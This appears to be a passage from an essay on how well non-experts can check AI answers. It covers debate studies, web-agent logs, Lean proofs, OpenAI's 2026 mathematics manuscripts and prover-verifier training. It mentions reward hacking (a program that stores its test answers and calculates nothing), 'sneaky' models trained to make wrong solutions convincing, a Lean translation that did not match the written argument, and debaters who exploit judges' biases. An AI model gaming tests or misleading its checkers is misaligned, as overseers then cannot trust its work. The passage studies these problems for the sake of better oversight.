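|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Yes, for up to five minutes | Story and selected passages | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | No, only quotations | One consultant | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | No, only quotations | Question and answers only | 60% | 88% |
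| Carro and colleagues | There was no source text | The same judges beforehand | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Human judges did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they were right 70.1% of the time with debate. The claims they judged included widely discussed ones about COVID-19, so many judges probably already knew something about the subject.

How debaters present their arguments can also affect the result. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include a logical fallacy or keep returning to an early piece of information. On average, these changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The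 experiment was too small to show which changes worked. The effects might partly cancel out if both sides used such tricks, but the researchers rewrote only one side at a time.

### When the last claim needs an expert

A debate can shorten a dispute but still leave it too hard for a layperson to understand. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not write an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts rely on concepts that make an argument much shorter, and they often trust those concepts because of long experience. An opponent can challenge one of these concepts in a single sentence, but the judge may have no way to evaluate the challenge.

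The rationale about the positive medical test shows how much an opponent can help. The patient was unlikely to notice that the author had left out the illness rate, but a competent opponent would point it out. The opponent might say that only 1% of people who take the test are ill, so her chance of having the disease is about 16%. The author might then reply that her doctor sent her for the test because she had symptoms, and that 20% of such patients are ill, which makes her chance about 83%.

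The two sides now disagree only about which rate applies to her. If her hospital has counted how many patients with the same symptoms turned out to be ill, and both sides accept the count, she can read the number herself. But if each side cites a different study and claims that its patients were more like her, she needs a doctor to help her decide which symptoms and risk factors matter.

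## When is checking easier for a non-expert?

Whether checking is easy depends on who is doing it and what that person would otherwise do. A doctor might settle the dispute about the patient's test in a minute, while the patient could spend an afternoon on it without making progress.

Suppose a non-expert has an AI system's answer to a question and ten minutes to spend. They can check the answer, ignore it and work on the question themselves, or accept it immediately. Checking is easier, in the sense that matters for supervision, if it makes them right more often than both of the other options.

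Non-experts will often pass the first test, because they couldn't reliably answer the question alone. The second test gets harder to pass as AI systems improve.

### Checking an AI system that is usually right

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and checkers accept 75% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, as people who read reasoning traces did in the exam experiment. Out of 1,000 answers:

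- 900 are right, of which checkers accept 675 and reject 225.
- 100 are wrong, of which checkers accept 54 and reject 46.

Checkers accept 729 of the 1,000 answers, and 92.6% of those are right, slightly better than the system's 90%. But only 72.1% of their verdicts are correct, whereas accepting every answer without reading it would be correct 90% of the time.

Half the answers in that experiment were wrong, so the rates, including the 72.1%, could be quite different for a system that is usually right.

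The general rule is simple. Compared with accepting everything, a checker gains whenever they reject a wrong answer and loses whenever they reject a right one. If the system is right with probability p, the hit rate is h and the false acceptance rate is f, checking gives more correct verdicts when

p(1 − h) < (1 − p)(1 − f)

With h = 0.75 and f = 0.54, this holds only if the system is right less than about 65% of the time. If the system is right 90% of the time, a checker who catches 46% of wrong answers would have to accept about 95% of right ones for the condition to hold.

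Counting verdicts treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the checker sends every rejected answer to an expert, the expert reviews 271 answers and finds 46 errors, compared with about 27 in 271 answers picked at random. That may be worth doing when a wrong answer is dangerous and an expert is available. But the benefit depends on the expert's review, because the non-expert's verdicts alone are still worse than accepting every answer.

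### Answers that people can try out

Checking is easiest for non-experts when they can test the answer and ignore the rationale. Suppose someone asks for a number x that makes x² − 7x + 10 equal zero, and the AI answers 5. They can put 5 into the formula and get 25 − 35 + 10 = 0, which takes arithmetic but no algebra. However, if they wanted the smallest such number, 5 is wrong because 2 also works. Putting 5 into the formula doesn't show whether a smaller number works.

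Wei's 2025 essay on the asymmetry of verification gives Sudoku and crosswords as examples. Solvers have to try many possibilities, but anyone can see whether a completed grid obeys the rules. His announcement of the essay, which OKX reposted, adds questions whose answers take a search through about 100 websites to find but are easy to confirm once found. It also mentions tasks where solving and checking are about equally hard, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to add them again.

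For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than finding one. In *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of Wei's essay, NOTA6 (2026) notes that writing an article can take less time than confirming every fact in it. A rationale is a short article, so it can also take less time to write than to check.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A non-expert can check the answer to a competition problem by comparing it with an answer key, or check a program by running a good set of tests. But the difficult part is writing the key or the tests, and the non-expert has to trust that someone else did that well.

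For example, a program that counts the days between two dates might pass fifty tests and still go wrong in 2100, which will not be a leap year. Someone who doesn't know the rule about century years would not think to test for it. An AI system that writes the program may also cheat. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists bypassing the tests as a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good evaluation without doing the task properly. The program could store the fifty pairs of dates with their answers and calculate nothing. Keeping some tests secret from the system makes this harder.

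Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. According to NOTA6, he considers a task easy to verify if:

- answers are objectively right or wrong
- each check takes seconds
- many answers can go through the check at once
- the result closely tracks the answer's real quality
- the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

These conditions describe what a developer needs for training. A computer can do all the checking, so the conditions can be met even when a layperson can't check the answer. If Wei is right, AI systems will improve fastest on tasks with good automatic checks. A person's own check will then add less on those tasks, and a system's excellent record on them may be weak evidence of how well it answers questions that nobody can test.

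### Looking at the record

People can also check some answers by looking at what the AI system looked at. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied this with web agents, which are AI systems that use a browser on someone's behalf. In one example, a student asks for the cheapest apartment in Detroit on a particular rental site. The agent has to choose the city, apply a student filter and sort by price. If it searches Highland Park instead of Detroit, it will still return a plausible address.

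An agent's full log would show the mistake, but few people would want to read it. In 96 logs the researchers examined, agents took an average of about 12 steps, and only about 3 of those mattered to the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the important pages, then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant parts. The student can see the wrong city in the search box and change it.

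Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four of the answers and an ordinary interface with links to the agent's sources for the other four. Both interfaces also showed the agent's steps. Participants had up to five minutes to submit the correct answer, which meant correcting the agent's answer if it was wrong.

| Result | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
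|---|---|---|
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Average time when correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

HANSEL saved a significant amount of time, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. In each of the first two rows, the difference is two answers out of 28.

Accepting every answer would have scored 50%, so checking was clearly better with either interface. But if the agent were right 90% of the time and people performed as they did in the study, they would be correct about 94% of the time with HANSEL and 86% with the ordinary interface, so checking would beat accepting every answer only with HANSEL. Once the agent was right 95% of the time, checking would have no advantage even with HANSEL. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants.

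The study can't show whether checking the agent's answer worked better than answering unaided, because everyone saw that answer. Some people more or less did the task themselves anyway. In about a quarter of the trials that people got right with the ordinary interface, they began by repeating the search in a browser.

Zhang and colleagues also found a risk of over-trust. Participants' average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it, while the difference in their accuracy was much smaller. Some mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether those steps were correct. HANSEL also missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, and even a complete record would show only where the agent looked.

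These tasks needed no special knowledge, and people delegate them because they are tedious, so the participants were not non-experts in the sense used here. The method should also work for a non-expert when the question is what a document contains. A tenant can confirm that clause 14 of a contract contains the sentence an AI system quoted, but may not know how a court would interpret it.

### How Lean checks a proof

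Mathematicians can now get much stronger assurance from a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs mechanically. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author states the theorem in a formal language and then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into steps that each apply a basic logical rule or a result already proved. A small core program called the kernel checks every step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

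For example, suppose the goal is to prove that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers. Lean's library contains this result under the name Nat.add_comm, so a proof that cites it passes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes what happens if the proof cites Nat.mul_comm instead. That result, a × b = b × a, is true but doesn't match the goal, so Lean reports an error, while a tired human reader might see a familiar name and not check it further.

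A Lean proof is a certificate, and Lean is the verifier. Someone who can't follow the mathematics can run the check, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. They have to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the proof doesn't add new axioms or use "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof, but Lean can list both.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose someone formalises Goldbach's conjecture but leaves out the condition that the two numbers in each sum must be prime. The statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Other mistakes are harder to see. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that uses subtraction can look right to a mathematician who doesn't know this but mean something other than what the author intended.

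Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, and everyone else can benefit once a reliable expert has done it. A layperson still has to trust that expert, but only about what the statement means.

### A wrong argument with a valid Lean proof

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true because the formula equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor can be negative in that range.

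One false proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² in place of the correct factors. Substituting x = 0 exposes the mistake, because the original formula gives 1 and the false one gives −1. When ChatGPT was asked to turn the false argument into a Lean proof, it returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been wrong.

The same issue arose with the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether equations for fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved it. The company published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found mismatches. In one place, the written proof states a bound that requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker.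 In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, a non-expert can be very confident in the theorem, but the Lean certificate gives them no reason to trust any particular step in the paper.

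Requiring a faithful translation of the written proof may not fix this. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can translate every proof faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than the halting problem. Like other worst-case results, this doesn't show that ordinary proofs are that hard to translate. But Bastounis and colleagues needed careful manual work by specialists for their own comparison.

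### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they covered 372 groups of related results and came from OpenAI's evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. No comparable group of human referees could keep up with the model's output.

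OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs and clarify the conditions under which results hold. Lean is very good at catching sign errors, which human readers often miss.

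But only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was most concerned about those without a Lean version.

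A layperson can run Lean on the results in the collection that have a formal proof, relying on experts for what the statements mean, but has almost no way to check the rest. Treating the lack of a formal proof as evidence that a result is false would mean rejecting many results that are probably right, so it is more sensible to regard these results as not yet checked.

Reading the papers is not much of an alternative, even for specialists. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of these texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an article republished by Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague had found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could not understand the paper. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results and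 got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. She did not say that this settled the matter, and a reader who can't follow the proof has no good way to decide which of the two AI systems is right.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes. Someone deciding whether to fund further work would want to know both.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, in the worst case, every method for solving 3-SAT, the problem that Young turned into one about ambiguous terms, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A disproof would mean that a faster method exists, but that method could still take far longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP would remain open.

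OpenAI published this proof with a Lean version. Inc. Russia reported that three complexity theorists would still examine the proof: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, and Ryan Williams of MIT.

OpenAI handled another of the three results, on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern particle physics, differently. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided whether it convinced them. Until OpenAI releases the proof, even other experts can judge the claim only as a layperson would, by how much they trust OpenAI and the committee.

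### Training models to write rationales that people can check

Most questions have no Lean version, so some researchers have tried to make written rationales easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They worked with grade-school mathematics problems and trained three kinds of model against one another:

- A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They called it a verifier, although it had no guarantee of soundness.
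- A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the small model would accept.
- A "sneaky" model learned to write incorrect solutions that the small model would accept.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. The paper also tested a method that trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept. As this training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful model's solutions. This was encouraging because the benefit carried over to people even though the training had used the small model's judgements.

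But people also became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The same training that made honest solutions clearer also made wrong ones more convincing, and a reader who sees only the text may not know which they are reading. The training also required problems with known answers, so that correct solutions could be rewarded. Developers don't have known answers for the questions where they most need human checkers' help.

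Ananthula and Kumarappan tried to tie rationales more directly to automatic checks, so that a rationale would carry the information a program had checked. Their models processed a rationale followed by a claim, such as that Lean would accept a certain proof, and a program supplied the correct verdict. During training, a simple classifier had to predict that verdict from the model's internal activity on the words of the rationale.

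With the extra training, the classifier was always right on the Lean examples, compared with about half the time without it. On a task about computer code, it was right 98.6% of the time. But the explanations that the model wrote for the code were useless because they described unrelated algorithms, even though they were fluent and contained a correct claim in the right format.

Ananthula and Kumarappan used small models, including GPT-2 from 2019, and a modern system would probably write much better explanations. Their result still matters for anyone designing labels for rationales that have passed a check. The model's internal activity matched the program's verdict almost perfectly, and its stated claim could be correct, but its explanation would have misled a reader about how the code worked. To help readers, the check has to cover the words they read.

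### Research that people can only argue about

Some questions can't be checked by running a test, opening a record or formalising a proof. Carlsmith discusses such questions in an essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

Carlsmith describes three kinds of research. The first, which he calls "number go up", has a clear measure of success, such as how well a model predicts text. The second is normal science, which has no single score. Scientists ask whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret its results. They still have a good record of reaching agreement, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. The third is conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political debate. People think, argue and come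 to a view, but they don't get to see the answer afterwards. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating such work fairly weak, and points to how long the disagreements last.

Carlsmith is more cautious than Leike, who claims that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research, because researchers can test its predictions. He worries more about conceptual work, such as an overall argument that a system is safe. He notes that researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

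Carlsmith mostly has expert evaluators in mind, and evaluation is harder for everyone else. A layperson can read a score if they trust whoever measured it, but judging the design of an experiment takes training. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated the important points.

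The table applies the definition of "easier" to common kinds of task, for cases where the AI system is usually right and the non-expert can't consult an expert about the answer being checked. The last column is a judgement, and for most of these tasks nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

| Task | What the checker must know | What they must trust | What they must notice | Is checking easier? |
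|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number that solves an equation | Arithmetic | That the equation fits the question | Other solutions, if they matter | Yes |
| A program with tests | How to run the tests | Whoever wrote the tests | Cases the tests leave out | Yes for what the tests cover, no for hidden flaws |
| A web agent's answer with its record | How to use the website | That the site is accurate | A wrong search or filter, or a missing page | Often, unless the agent is very reliable |
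| A quotation from a document | How to read the document | That the document is genuine | Nearby text that changes the meaning | Yes for what it says, less often for what follows from it |
| A theorem with a Lean proof | How to run Lean | The kernel, and an expert's reading of the formal statement | Added axioms and uses of "sorry" | Yes for the theorem, no for the written proof |
| A written proof alone | The mathematics | Results the proof cites | Gaps, false steps, or proof of a different statement | Rarely |
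| A medical or legal rationale | The subject | Figures, studies and sources | Missing facts and exceptions | Rarely |
| A forecast, strategy or philosophical argument | The subject and the opposing arguments | The author's judgement | Objections the author left out | No, and often not for experts either |
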